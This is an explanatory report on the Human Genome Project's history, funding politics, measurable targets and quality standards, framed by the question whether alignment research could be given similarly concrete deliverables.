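# The Human Genome Project: how a targeted funding surge built a lasting field, and whether alignment research could be given so concrete a goal

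## What was the Human Genome Project, and what did it have to produce?

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort, running from 1990 to 2003, to work out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) paid for the American work. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, led the work in the United Kingdom, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. The project also produced maps of the human chromosomes, the genomes of a bacterium, a yeast, a worm and a fruit fly, better sequencing machines, and research on the ethics of genetic information.

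After the project ended, biologists went on to sequence many more people and species, and the price of sequencing fell sharply. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* puts the cost of one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. Why did this surge of money leave a lasting field, and could funders do the same where the goal is harder to state, as in alignment research? Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

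In this report, a *targeted funding surge* is a rapid, earmarked rise in money for one research area or goal. The annual American genome budget, for example, rose from $27.9 million in 1988 to $134.8 million in 1991 and $437 million in 2003, according to DOE's *Human Genome Project Budget*. A *deliverable* is a product described precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether they have received it. "Production projects rise or fall on deliverables," wrote Collins, Morgan and Patrinos in *The Human Genome Project*, their 2003 account of managing the work for NIH, the Wellcome Trust and DOE. A *self-sustaining field* keeps its people, users and income after its founding programme ends, and draws that income from several funders, since a field with only one can vanish in a single budget round. A government can fund a surge without specifying a deliverable, and even a surge that produces its deliverable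 may not leave a self-sustaining field.

### DNA, genes and the hunt for a disease gene

DNA is a long molecule made of two strands wound around each other. Each strand carries a series of small chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). The order of the bases is called the sequence. An A on one strand always sits opposite a T on the other, and a C opposite a G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Biologists therefore measure the length of DNA in base pairs, counting each pair as one letter of the sequence, and use kb, Mb and Gb for a thousand, a million and a billion base pairs.

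A genome is the whole of an organism's DNA. One copy of the human genome is about 3 Gb long, divided among the chromosomes, and most cells carry two copies, one from each parent. The project set out to sequence a single representative copy. It belonged to nobody in particular: about 70 percent of it came from one anonymous donor and the rest from 19 others, according to the fact sheet NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that ran its share of the project.)

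A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. The cell reads those instructions three bases at a time, and each triplet specifies one of the protein's building blocks. A single wrong base can cause illness, as in sickle cell anaemia. The protein-coding parts of genes take up only about 1.5 percent of the genome, and in 1990 nobody knew how many genes there were. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), NIH and DOE's joint plan for the project's first five years, gave a rough estimate of 50,000 to 100,000. The finished sequence lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000.

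One use of a sequence is to help find the gene behind an inherited disease whose cause is unknown. *Primer on Molecular Genetics* (Casey, Cantor and Spengler, 1992), an introduction that DOE published for lay readers, describes how geneticists of the time searched for such a gene. They collected DNA from affected families and looked for a marker, a detectable spot where people's DNA differs, that the sick relatives had inherited and the healthy ones had not. Such a marker probably lay near the gene, but it gave only a rough location. The human map of 1992 had about one marker every 3 Mb, with an estimated hundred genes between neighboring markers.

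Researchers crossed that gap by chromosome walking. They took a DNA fragment containing one marker and used its end to find an overlapping fragment in a large unsorted collection. They used the far end of the new fragment to find another, and so on until they reached the marker on the other side. After that, they had to sequence likely genes from sick and healthy people and look for a consistent difference. Now that the genome sequence is in a public database, a researcher who knows the two markers can look up the letters between them instead of walking. NHGRI and DOE's completion announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), reports that geneticists had found fewer than 100 human disease genes when the project began and more than 1,400 by its end. We can't tell from these counts alone how many of the discoveries were due to the project.

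### How laboratories read DNA in 1990

No machine of the time could read a chromosome from one end to the other. The standard method, named after the British biochemist Frederick Sanger, worked on short fragments. It inferred the sequence of each fragment from partial copies that each ended at a known base.

A technician divided many identical single strands of the fragment among four tubes. Each tube also received a primer (a short piece of DNA that sticks to a known spot, where copying starts), an enzyme that builds a matching strand from that point, and a supply of all four bases. The technician also added a small amount of a different altered base to each tube: altered A in the first, altered C in the second, and so on. The enzyme will add an altered base to a growing strand, but nothing can attach after it, so the copy ends there. Because normal A far outnumbered altered A in the first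 tube, copies ended at different As at random. Among millions of copies, some ended at each A in the stretch.

The technician then loaded the four batches side by side onto a slab of gel and applied an electric field. Short fragments travel through gel faster than long ones, and the method can separate fragments that differ by a single base. If the new strand is GATCA, the G tube contains fragments one base long, the A tube two and five, the T tube three, and the C tube four. Sorted by length, the fragments end in G, A, T, C and A, which is the sequence of the strand.

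By 1990 machines could do the final reading automatically, but much of the preparation was still done by hand. NIH and DOE estimated the cost at $2 to $5 per finished base in laboratories that sequenced routinely, and more elsewhere. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could produce about 2,000 finished bases a day. At that rate, the human genome would take one person some 6,000 working years. Two years later, Casey and colleagues were more pessimistic. They estimated that the best equipment would produce 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year, and that sequencing alone would take 30,000 work-years and at least $3 billion. By 1990 researchers had sequenced slightly more than 5 Mb of human DNA, in scattered pieces that made up less than 0.2 percent of the genome.

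Besides being slow, sequencing produced only short reads. A Sanger read gives a few hundred bases, and even a decade later typical reads were 500 to 600 bases long, according to Tulane University's *Human genome sequence*. To recover anything longer, researchers broke many copies of the same DNA at random points, read the pieces, and had a computer look for reads whose ends matched. Six million reads of 500 bases would cover the genome exactly once, but without the overlaps needed for matching, so a real project needs several times that number. (Celera Genomics, the company that raced the public project, ran 27 million sequencing reactions.) The genome also contains many repeated passages, which make matching harder. If a repeat is longer than a read, a read from inside it fits equally well everywhere the repeat occurs, and the computer may join two regions that are far apart.

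### Why maps came first

The project's approach was to cut the genome into large pieces, work out where each piece belonged, and then sequence the pieces one at a time. This made assembly easier because a repeat found in a hundred places across the genome may appear only once in a given piece. Casey and colleagues describe successively smaller fragments, starting with ones of about 400 kb grown inside yeast cells, then 40 kb, then 4 kb. Los Alamos Science's *Mapping the Genome* (1992) describes the last stage, in which laboratories often copied inserts of 500 to 2,000 bases in a virus that infects bacteria, sequenced each one, and assembled the results by computer.

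Putting large pieces in order requires a *physical map*, which places markers or cloned DNA fragments along the chromosome by their distance in bases. Laboratories made these maps by several incompatible methods, so their results were hard to compare. A 1989 proposal called for labeling every mapped item with a sequence-tagged site, a short sequence that occurs only once in the genome. Any laboratory could then find the site from its published sequence, without sending for a sample, and so check another laboratory's work.

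A *genetic map* orders markers by how often parents pass them on together. When the body makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments. A swap often separates markers that are far apart but seldom separates markers that are close together. Markers that are separated in one percent of transmissions are one centimorgan (cM) apart, which in humans corresponds on average to about 1 Mb. If a father carries the gene for Huntington's disease and a harmless marker on the same chromosome, and nearly all of his children inherit both or neither, the two must be close. Swaps are more frequent in some regions than in others, so the genetic map is stretched in some places and compressed in others relative to a physical map.

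The order of work also had a more practical reason. Scientists who assessed the project in 1988 thought existing methods were good enough to make a detailed genetic map and a partial physical one, but nowhere near good enough to sequence 3 billion bases. Disease researchers could also use the maps right away. NIH and DOE therefore devoted the first phase to mapping and developing new technology, and postponed large-scale human sequencing until it became much cheaper.

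### Draft and finished sequence

The large-scale sequencing that came later produced two grades of sequence. A *working draft* covers most of the genome but has gaps and a higher error rate. For *finished sequence*, the project allowed no more than one error in 10,000 bases and required gaps to be closed wherever the methods of the day allowed.

By NHGRI and DOE's figures, the draft of June 2000 covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. The finished version of 2003 covered 99 percent of that part, with fewer than 400 gaps. The average base sat in an unbroken run of 81,900 bases in the draft and more than 27 million in the finished sequence. Longer runs leave far fewer gaps where someone searching a region for a rare mutation could miss it.

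The finished sequence of 2003 covered 99 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome. NHGRI notes that it covered 92 percent of the whole genome, and that most of the remainder was highly repetitive DNA the project had never undertaken to sequence. Another consortium filled in the rest in 2022. The project could still declare success in 2003 because its standard allowed gaps that no available method could close.

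### Dates, payers and cost

The main dates are these:

- **1 October 1990:** NIH and DOE put their first five-year plan into effect, which marks the formal start.
- **26 June 2000:** the public consortium has a working draft in the public domain and announces it.
- **February 2001:** the consortium and Celera publish their draft sequences in the same week, in *Nature*, and *Science* respectively.
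- **14 April 2003:** the consortium announces completion, more than two years ahead of the 2005 target.

Twenty centres in six countries did the human sequencing, and no single body controlled the funding. In the United States, NIH spent more than DOE. DOE had come to genetics because it had long studied the health effects of radiation, and it brought national laboratories that were used to running large technical projects. Collins and colleagues describe the Wellcome Trust as a smaller funder that could make commitments without waiting for a legislature. Other governments funded their own centres.

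The project's cost is usually given as $2.7 billion, against an original forecast of about $3 billion, both in 1991 dollars. The yearly sums in DOE's table, which are not adjusted for inflation, add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003. Both totals cover only American funding, and they include far more than human sequencing: mapping, new technology, the genomes of other organisms, ethics research and management.

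NHGRI estimates that the draft human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide, of which NIH paid 50 to 60 percent, and that turning it into finished sequence cost about $150 million. Mapping cost at least tens of millions more and probably hundreds of millions. The institute puts the total for the human sequence itself at $500 million to $1 billion. It also estimates that a second reference genome, made with the methods of 2003, would have cost around $50 million.

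The $2.7 billion is thus a poor measure of what one genome cost, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand decline to use it as a starting point for tracking prices. It is the better of the two figures for what it took to build genomics, since later researchers went on using the machines, maps and methods it paid for. But it is still too low, because it leaves out foreign spending, which is difficult to estimate.

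## How did a disputed proposal get its own money?

The American genome programme grew out of two separate ideas. A university chancellor had one while trying to win back a lost donation, and a DOE official had the other while reading about radiation damage. Neither idea came from NIH, the main funder of the country's biologists.

### Two starting points

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist, was chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz. A foundation had given $36 million towards a telescope, and the university returned it after another donor offered to pay for the entire telescope. According to Cook-Deegan (1991), in *Biomedical Politics*, Sinsheimer began looking in late 1984 for a project attractive enough to recover the money, and settled on an institute to sequence the human genome. He also wanted the young campus to become known for biology, as UC Santa Cruz's *Backgrounder*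 acknowledges. In May 1985 he held a workshop in Santa Cruz, where experts agreed that genetic maps, physical maps and faster sequencing were all worth pursuing. No donor came forward, and the institute was never founded. But the workshop won over Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate who had co-invented a way to sequence DNA, and he took the idea to the leaders of molecular biology.

The DOE idea goes back to a December 1984 meeting of 19 scientists at Alta, a Utah ski resort. According to *The Alta Summit, December 1984* (Cook-Deegan, 1989), DOE wanted to know whether new methods could detect extra mutations in the children of atomic bomb survivors. Studies of more than 12,000 such children had found no increase. Their parents' average dose should have raised the mutation rate by about 30 percent. To detect a rise that small, researchers would have had to examine some 45 Gb of the children's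 DNA, about fifteen genomes' worth, and four to five times as much from the parents. The scientists concluded that only an enormous programme could do this.

One participant took what he had learned back to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions and was preparing a report on mutations. In October 1985 Charles DeLisi, the new head of DOE's health research office, was reading a draft of that report when he thought of a project to sequence the whole genome.

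DeLisi's colleague David Smith warned him that critics would call the work drudgery, and DeLisi replied that the only choice was whether to spread the drudgery over thirty years or ten. He took $4.5 million from DOE's existing 1987 budget to start the project, and by December 1986 he had agreed a multi-year budget with the White House budget office. His scientific advisers did not discuss costs until the following February.

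### From $100 million to $3 billion

Around the time of the Santa Cruz workshop, the project was expected to cost about $100 million over ten to twenty years, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. That was roughly the price of the single institute Sinsheimer's group had in mind, which would cost $25 million to $40 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

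In June 1986, at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, Gilbert estimated the cost at $3 billion, simply by multiplying three billion bases by a dollar each. The audience of some 300 reacted badly. David Botstein, a geneticist who had helped devise the modern method of genetic mapping, warned his colleagues against becoming "indentured" to a sequencing project, and they applauded. He said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. Many in the audience also feared for their own grants.

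Later budgets were calculated differently. In February 1987 DOE's advisers were discussing $20 million to $40 million a year, the most they thought politically possible, when the biologist Leroy Hood arrived late with a list of technologies that would cost $200 million to $300 million. He asked whether the budget should determine their plans or follow from them, and they settled on $200 million. DOE's Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee then recommended starting with $40 million in 1989 and reaching $200 million a year within five years.

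In 1988 the National Research Council and the Office of Technology Assessment arrived at similar annual sums. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people shaped the figures, including Hood, who advised all three groups. Cook-Deegan explains that the groups mostly estimated how many people the work could usefully employ, and that the Office of Technology Assessment's staff distrusted any projection beyond two years.

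### The plan of 1988

The National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the national academies, changed what the $3 billion was for. Its committee looked likely to split. The chairman, Bruce Alberts, had published an editorial against large targeted efforts in biology, and Botstein was a member. So was Gilbert, whose forceful advocacy hardened the sceptics' opposition. Gilbert then left to start a company to sequence the genome privately. Maynard Olson, who was mapping the yeast genome, replaced him, and the committee found it easier to agree.

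The National Research Council's unanimous report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), backed a project that would map the genome first and sequence it later. Laboratories would also study the mouse, the fruit fly, a worm, yeast and bacteria, because biologists can often find a human gene's counterpart in a simpler organism and experiment on it there. Delaying the human sequence also addressed the objection that sequencing was too slow. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, had estimated that it would take a century, which *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concedes was about right for the methods of 1985.

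Olson supplied a test for deciding which work to fund. In the committee's final version, a genome grant had to have the potential to improve the scale or efficiency of mapping or sequencing five- to tenfold. An attempt to sequence a continuous stretch of a million bases might qualify, since the record for a single laboratory project was then 150,000. But a proposal to sequence one interesting 10,000-base gene by standard methods would not qualify, however good the biology, and its author should apply elsewhere. NIH and DOE later turned the plan into dated targets in their five-year plans.

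The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years. In Cook-Deegan's breakdown, $60 million would go to ten research centres and another $60 million to grants and technology. Construction and equipment would take $55 million in the early years, and the remaining $25 million would cover administration, quality control, and the storage of data and DNA samples. The total was again $3 billion, but it now covered more than the human sequence.

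The centres were to be medium-sized, with 30 to 100 people each. The committee advised against one or a few large production centres for the time being, arguing that small laboratories had invented nearly all the methods modern biology depended on.

The National Research Council also insisted that Congress add the money to existing biomedical research funds instead of taking it from them. The sum would be about 3 percent of federal spending on biology, and nearly seven times what NIH and DOE were then spending on the early stages. The Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* put that early spending at about $30 million.

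### Two agencies in Congress

NIH was slow to support the project. When its director, James Wyngaarden, heard of DOE's plan in June 1986, he compared it to the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build a bomber. But many of the scientists NIH funded opposed the project, and he did not want to get too far ahead of them. In 1987 NIH invited applications for mapping work but kept to its usual peer-reviewed grants to individual scientists, as The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants* reported.

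Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico was a patron of DOE, which had two large weapons laboratories in his state. He wanted the laboratories to have other work if the Cold War ended, so in 1987 he introduced a bill to put DOE in charge of a national genome project. The bill alarmed biologists and NIH's allies in the Senate, who negotiated a version that gave the two agencies joint leadership.

Wyngaarden got NIH's first genome money through a yearly exchange with Congress. The Reagan administration routinely requested less for NIH than Congress meant to give, so the appropriations committees would ask the director what he would do with each extra $100 million. In 1987 he included $30 million for genome research in the fifth $100 million. The House voted $30 million and the Senate $6 million. They settled on the midpoint, $18 million, which a general budget cut reduced to $17.2 million.

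President Reagan signed the bill in December 1987, two months before the research council released its report, so the first money cannot have resulted from the report. But the report helped Wyngaarden ask for more. When a House chairman asked in 1988 how NIH's request for $28 million fitted with the council's figure of $200 million, Wyngaarden could answer that larger requests would follow.

Congress still had to decide who was in charge. The research council had recommended a single lead agency without naming one, which didn't help much because NIH and DOE both already had budgets and patrons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Mapping Our Genes* (1988) more realistically favoured an interagency task force, and the Senate voted 88 to 1 to create one. In autumn 1988 the two agencies signed an agreement to cooperate, largely to keep the House from imposing a structure on them. Their rivalry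 probably helped the project. In Cook-Deegan's judgement, NIH would almost certainly have responded more slowly and less forcefully without the push from DOE.

### Why a separate NIH unit mattered

NIH's first genome money went to the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, its main funder of basic genetics. The institute's director, Ruth Kirschstein, wanted to protect individual grants. She pointed out that NIH was already spending $313 million a year on research that involved mapping or sequencing, $90 million of it on humans. The project's advocates thought this missed the point, because hardly any of that work was meant to complete a map.

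That institute would have held the genome money alongside the grants that critics wanted to protect. In February 1988 an advisory committee urged Wyngaarden to create a unit outside the existing institutes, so that the project would not seem to compete with their programmes, according to Elke Jordan's *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*. Jordan ran the new office from day to day. She moved into an attic on the NIH campus in October 1988 with a secretary, two empty desks and no budget. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, became the office's part-time director.

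A year later the office became a centre, the future NHGRI, with its own appropriation and the power to award grants. Its staff could now defend the project to Congress on its own merits, but a separate, fast-growing budget was also an easy target. In the 1990 budget negotiations, one proposal would have moved $12 million of the $62 million request to programmes for homeless people, and the Senate wanted to leave the genome money in the old institute. The House version prevailed, and the new centre received $59.5 million.

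### The opponents' case

Scientists argued most angrily about the project in 1990, after it had its money. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the country urging them to protest against "a waste of national resources". University departments sent in letters and petitions. In July Rechsteiner and Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, testified against the project at a Senate hearing. Jordan recalls that her office received so many complaints that it wrote a standard reply.

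Rechsteiner's supporters were mainly worried about money. Grants were scarce, and a scientist who had just lost one could see the NIH genome budget doubling in a single year. Advocates replied that the project used new money, but Cook-Deegan found that nobody could show this. NIH staff privately estimated that $5 million of the first $17.2 million came from existing funds. Cook-Deegan thought NIH would probably have received the genome money anyway and spent it on other research.

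A better reply was that the sums were small. The genome programme took just under 1 percent of NIH's budget in 1990, and planners expected it to reach about 2 percent. The same money might have paid for 3 to 4 percent more individual grants, so the choice was between those grants and a set of maps that every geneticist could use. Even so, the biochemist Paul Berg, commenting on Cook-Deegan's history, called the failure to plan for a general shortage of research funds a serious deficiency.

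Davis argued instead that an organised project was unnecessary, because individual researchers would map and sequence the genome in the course of their ordinary work. They were already sequencing the genes that mattered to their own questions, but in 1986 they were adding only about 2 million bases a year. At that rate, sequencing the genome would take more than a thousand years. Gilbert guessed that it would take a hundred years without a special effort.

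The grant system's record also weakened Davis's case. NIH had declined several times to pay for a genetic map, and its reviewers had rejected proposals for physical maps of human chromosomes. Instead, a company, Collaborative Research, and a charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, paid for the two laboratories that found more than half the markers on the human map of 1987. Without a shared map, every laboratory hunting for a gene had to search for its DNA from scratch. The National Research Council expected an ordered collection of DNA fragments to end this duplication and so quickly pay for itself. This suggests that ordinary grants were a poor way to build shared maps, though cheaper sequencing might eventually have produced the whole genome anyway.

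Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned the value of the sequence itself, since so little of the genome codes for protein. At a dollar a base, only about $45 million of a $3 billion sequencing bill would have gone to the 1.5 percent that codes for protein. Nobody knew what most of the rest did, if it did anything.

The 1988 plan addressed part of this objection by starting with maps, and Weinberg later said that he had never opposed a concerted mapping effort. To answer the rest, the council relied on comparisons between species. Evolution tends to preserve sequences that matter, so a non-coding stretch that is nearly the same in humans and mice probably has a function. But biologists needed both species' sequences to find such stretches, and in 1990 they could only guess how many there would be.

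### The comparison with the Super Collider

In the same years, Congress was also funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar particle accelerator in Texas, but cancelled it in 1993 before physicists could use it. Jordan writes that people often compared the two projects, and that her office had a good answer, which was that the genome project did not have to build an expensive machine before it produced results. Half a genetic map, unlike half a collider, is already useful to someone looking for a disease gene, and the sequence of a yeast or a worm is useful even if the human one never follows. The British geneticist Walter Bodmer had made the same point about space travel in 1986, saying there was no good in getting a man a third of the way to Mars.

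The work was also easy to divide, because one laboratory could map all or part of a chromosome without waiting for the others. Anderson wrote in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* that by 1989 the collider's funding was in doubt, while the genome budget seemed to be "going nowhere but up". Partial results were useful, but it still wasn't safe to stop early because, as Cook-Deegan noted, the full value of the maps depended on completing them.

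### Money for ethics

Bioethicists and members of the public also worried about designer babies and about employers and insurers using genetic tests against people. The history of eugenics made them slow to trust geneticists. At the press conference announcing his appointment in October 1988, Watson said that the NIH programme should spend some of its money on the ethical implications of the work. NIH's advisers agreed to set aside 3 percent of the genome budget, about $1.8 million in 1990, though Jordan gives the share as 5 percent. In November 1989, a DOE official told Senator Al Gore that the department had made no such commitment. Gore urged it to make one and warned that the question would come up at future hearings.

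According to Jordan, who was not a neutral observer, people responded by writing grant applications instead of letters of complaint. A cynic could call that buying off the critics, but her office invited proposals on awkward subjects, including the eugenics movement and the misuse of behavioural genetics.

The scientific critics changed their minds for a different reason. Jordan writes that once laboratories started releasing the sequences of model organisms, even ardent opponents saw their value, and biologists began lobbying to have their own favourite organism sequenced next.

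## How was the goal made precise enough to manage?

"Sequence the human genome" is too broad an instruction for a laboratory to know what to do this year or for a funder to know whether the laboratory is behind. NIH and DOE therefore broke the project into countable outputs, such as markers on a map and bases in a database, and set dates for most of them. They published their targets in 1990 and rewrote them in 1993 and 1998.

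### The targets of 1990

For the genetic map, NIH and DOE wanted markers 2 to 5 centimorgans (cM) apart within five years. The genome is roughly 3,000 cM long, so that spacing requires 600 to 1,500 evenly spaced markers. The National Research Council had asked for a spacing of 1 cM, which would take about 3,000 markers.

For the physical map, the agencies wanted a sequence-tagged site about every 100 kb, or 30,000 across the genome. They also wanted laboratories to join cloned fragments into unbroken runs of 2 Mb. This was demanding because a typical run in 1990 consisted of two to six overlapping fragments of at most 40 kb each.

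The five-year target for sequencing was a price of $0.50 a base. At the 1990 price of $2 to $5, sequencing the human genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. At $0.50, it would cost $1.5 billion, half of what planners expected the whole project to cost. The agencies would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the price fell well below $0.50.

In the meantime, laboratories would sequence 10 Mb of human DNA in pilot projects, working on continuous regions of 200 kb to 1 Mb. A laboratory could have sequenced more DNA in total by working on many short pieces, but that would have been a poor test of methods meant for a whole genome.

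Some of the goals had no numbers. The ethics goal was to "develop programs" and identify the major issues, and the technology transfer goal was to "enhance the already close working relationships with industry". It's hard to see how the agencies could have failed to meet either goal.

The numerical targets specified what the project should produce but left the methods open. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, all of NHGRI, recall in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that advisers had cautioned the agencies against naming approaches or technologies in the plan.

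Work on the genetic map soon showed why this was good advice. The 1987 human map had 403 markers that laboratories found slow and laborious to test. By 1991 geneticists doubted that such markers would ever produce a 1 cM map, and NHGRI started a stopgap project to make a much coarser one, with markers 10 to 15 cM apart.

Microsatellites, a new kind of marker, then made the stopgap obsolete. They are places where a short run of DNA letters repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Any laboratory could test for one with the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. In 1994 the French laboratory Généthon published a map of 2,066 microsatellites, and it then worked with several other groups on a map of 5,826 markers with an average spacing of 0.7 cM. NHGRI reduced its funding for genetic mapping and encouraged its grantees to move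 to physical maps. If the 1990 plan had set a target number of the old markers, laboratories would have had a reason to keep producing them.

### The revisions of 1993 and 1998

The first plan was supposed to last until 1995, but the agencies replaced it two years early. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), Collins, writing for NIH, and Galas, writing for DOE, thought sequencing might reach $0.50 a base by 1996, but they saw that a price target was not enough. A laboratory can sequence cheaply and still sequence very little, and at the rates they foresaw, nobody would finish the human genome by 2005.

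They therefore added a target for capacity. By 1998, laboratories should be able to sequence 50 Mb a year, counting all species, and should have completed 80 Mb in total. Collins and Galas wanted $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The whole American project had received $170.6 million in 1993, though planners had estimated that it needed $218.9 million.

They also dropped one of the original targets. The 1990 plan called for raising the number of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in training to about 600 a year by the fifth year. Collins and Galas called this "unattainable" because too few places could train people in work that combined biology with computing, engineering and other subjects. The agencies could fund student places much faster than universities could find people to teach such a new subject. Collins and Galas expected the new genome centres to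 help, but they set no new number and wrote that quality mattered more than quantity.

By the autumn of 1998, laboratories had sequenced only about 6 percent of the human genome. NIH staff drafted a third plan and presented it to some 200 people at a conference centre in Virginia. Guyer and colleagues write that many of them found serious fault with it, and the group spent three days restructuring it. The revised plan moved the completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003. The planners thought the technology was ready, and they also liked that 2003 was the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of the double helix.

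The 1998 plan also added a working draft of the genome, because Celera had announced that it would sequence the genome itself and sell access to the data, and the public project needed something to release before 2003. In the version of this goal that NHGRI gave to grant applicants, draft and finished sequence together were to cover at least 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001, with at least 99 percent accuracy.

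The sequencing centres had first tested the idea over the summer. Each sequenced a region of its choice by both strategies, and biologists who tried the draft data found them fairly useful, though less so than the finished sequence the project had promised. Almost everyone involved concluded that a draft was worth having early, provided the project still completed the sequence. In February 1999 the centres agreed to bring the draft forward again, to the spring of 2000.

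The table sets the main targets beside the results, most of which come from a list that Collins and colleagues published in 2003.

| | 1990 plan | 1993 plan | 1998 plan | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Markers 2 to 5 cM apart by 1995 | Same | Already met | 1 cM, September 1994 |
| Physical map | A marker every 100 kb (about 30,000) by 1995 | Same spacing, by 1998 | Already met | 52,000 markers, October 1998 |
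| Sequence | 10 Mb of human and 20 Mb of other DNA by 1995 | 80 Mb, all species, by 1998 | Human draft by end of 2001, finished by end of 2003 | 291 Mb, all species, October 1998; human draft June 2000, finished April 2003 |
| Capacity | No target | 50 Mb a year by 1998 | 500 Mb a year by 2003 | Over 1,400 Mb a year, November 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | $0.50 by 1995 | $0.50 expected by 1996 | $0.25 by 2003 | Under $0.09, November 2002 |
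| Trainees | 600 a year by 1995 | No number | No number | Target dropped |

The record is impressive, but the official list slightly overstates it. Collins and colleagues compared the results with the latest version of each goal and left training and ethics off their list. For the physical map, they reported the number of markers but not the 2 Mb runs of joined fragments. Guyer and colleagues describe physical mapping as the most difficult and problematic part of the project in some ways. Some of the large cloned fragments lost DNA as they grew, and others joined pieces from different parts of the genome.

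The project also reached its $0.50 target late. In October 1998, three years after the original deadline, the large centres were still paying about $0.50 on average for a finished base. The 1990 plan required the price to fall "well below" that level before full-scale human sequencing, but NIH had already invited applications for it in January 1998.

The project depended on sequencing capacity growing well beyond the 1993 target of 50 Mb a year. At that rate, three billion bases would take 60 years. To sequence them between 1998 and 2005, laboratories would have had to average more than 400 Mb a year, over eight times the target. Collins and Galas assumed that capacity would grow exponentially, so they treated 50 Mb a year as a stage in that growth.

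Even the 1998 target of 500 Mb a year was too low for its own deadline. The centres had about 2.8 Gb left to finish in little more than five years, which required around 540 Mb a year from the start. NIH and DOE had called 500 Mb a minimum, and the centres went far beyond it. At 1,400 Mb a year, the whole genome takes just over two years. This fits the figures in *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence*, which show the finished share of the human genome rising from 25 percent in 2001 to 99 percent in 2003.

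### What counted as a base

These numbers meant little until the laboratories counted in the same way. When NHGRI began paying for pilot projects in human sequencing in the mid-1990s, it asked each laboratory to set yearly targets, then found that the laboratories were reporting completed sequence in many different ways.

The agencies had set the accuracy standard at one error in 10,000 bases so that nearly all the differences researchers found between people or between species would be real. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one base in 1,000. If a researcher compares 10,000 perfectly read bases from a patient with the reference sequence, there will be about ten real differences and, at the project's standard, one error in the reference. At the 99 percent accuracy set for the working draft, there could be a hundred errors alongside the ten real differences. A draft like that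 can still help someone find a gene, but it's almost useless for finding a single changed base.

To apply the standard, a laboratory had to know how likely each base was to be wrong. Phil Green's Phred program, published in 1998, supplied an estimate. A sequencing machine records a series of peaks, one for each base, and where the peaks are blurred or crowded the reading is less certain. Phred estimates the probability P that a base is wrong and converts it into a score:

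Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

If the chance of error is one in 100, then P is 0.01 and the score is 20. Each additional ten points means an error is ten times less likely, so a score of 30 means one in 1,000, and a score of 40, the project's standard, means one in 10,000.

A single read rarely reaches a score of 40 along its whole length, but laboratories read each stretch several times. If two reads agree on a base, each has a score of 20, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the scores add up to 40. But errors aren't always independent, because some sequencing chemistries tend to make the same mistake in the same place. When that happens, another read by the same method raises the combined score without improving accuracy.

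NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust agreed to credit a laboratory only for bases that met the Phred equivalent of one error in 10,000 and that it had deposited in a public database. The two funders paid for most of the large-scale human sequencing, so their rule became the standard for the whole project. A laboratory got no credit for rushing out poor data or withholding good data, and outsiders could examine the same sequence as the funders. NHGRI made its targets a condition of its large sequencing awards, so the rule also affected which laboratories got more money.

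Costs needed a common definition too. Some laboratories left out items that others included, so their prices per base were not comparable. NHGRI staff proposed that every laboratory report its full cost, including reagents, labour, equipment and overheads, and the laboratories agreed. NIH pays overheads as part of its awards, so it could not budget for the rest of the genome without them. For example, if a laboratory spent $0.20 a base on reagents and $0.30 on everything else, but reported only the reagents, NIH would budget $600 million for a genome that would cost $1.5 billion.

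Full costs also allow a fairer comparison over time. The 1990 estimate of $2 to $5 a base already included salaries and overheads, so the fall to under $0.09 was at least 22-fold and perhaps more than 55-fold. Guyer and colleagues put the reduction at 100,000-fold or more, which can't be right for the years of the project if the 1990 estimate was even roughly correct.

### Checking each other's work

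A Phred score is only a program's estimate of how reliably it identified an individual base. If a laboratory joins two similar stretches of DNA that lie far apart, the sequence will be wrong even if every base has an excellent score. JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, argued in its review of the project that a quantitative understanding of data quality was almost as important as the sequence itself.

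In the spring of 1997 NHGRI had the laboratories check one another. Its staff picked two completed clones (long pieces of human DNA copied in bacteria) at random from each of the human sequencing pilot projects, and sent the original files from the sequencing machines to two other laboratories. The checkers reassembled the sequence and counted the places where their version differed from the one in the public database. The two checkers did not always agree, but in most cases they could clearly tell good data from poor.

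In a second round, the checkers also resequenced the DNA wherever the versions differed, to find out which was right. They found 120 single-base discrepancies in 1.59 Mb, or about one in 13,000 bases. The standard would have allowed 159, so the laboratories met it as a group. Most, but not all, also met it individually.

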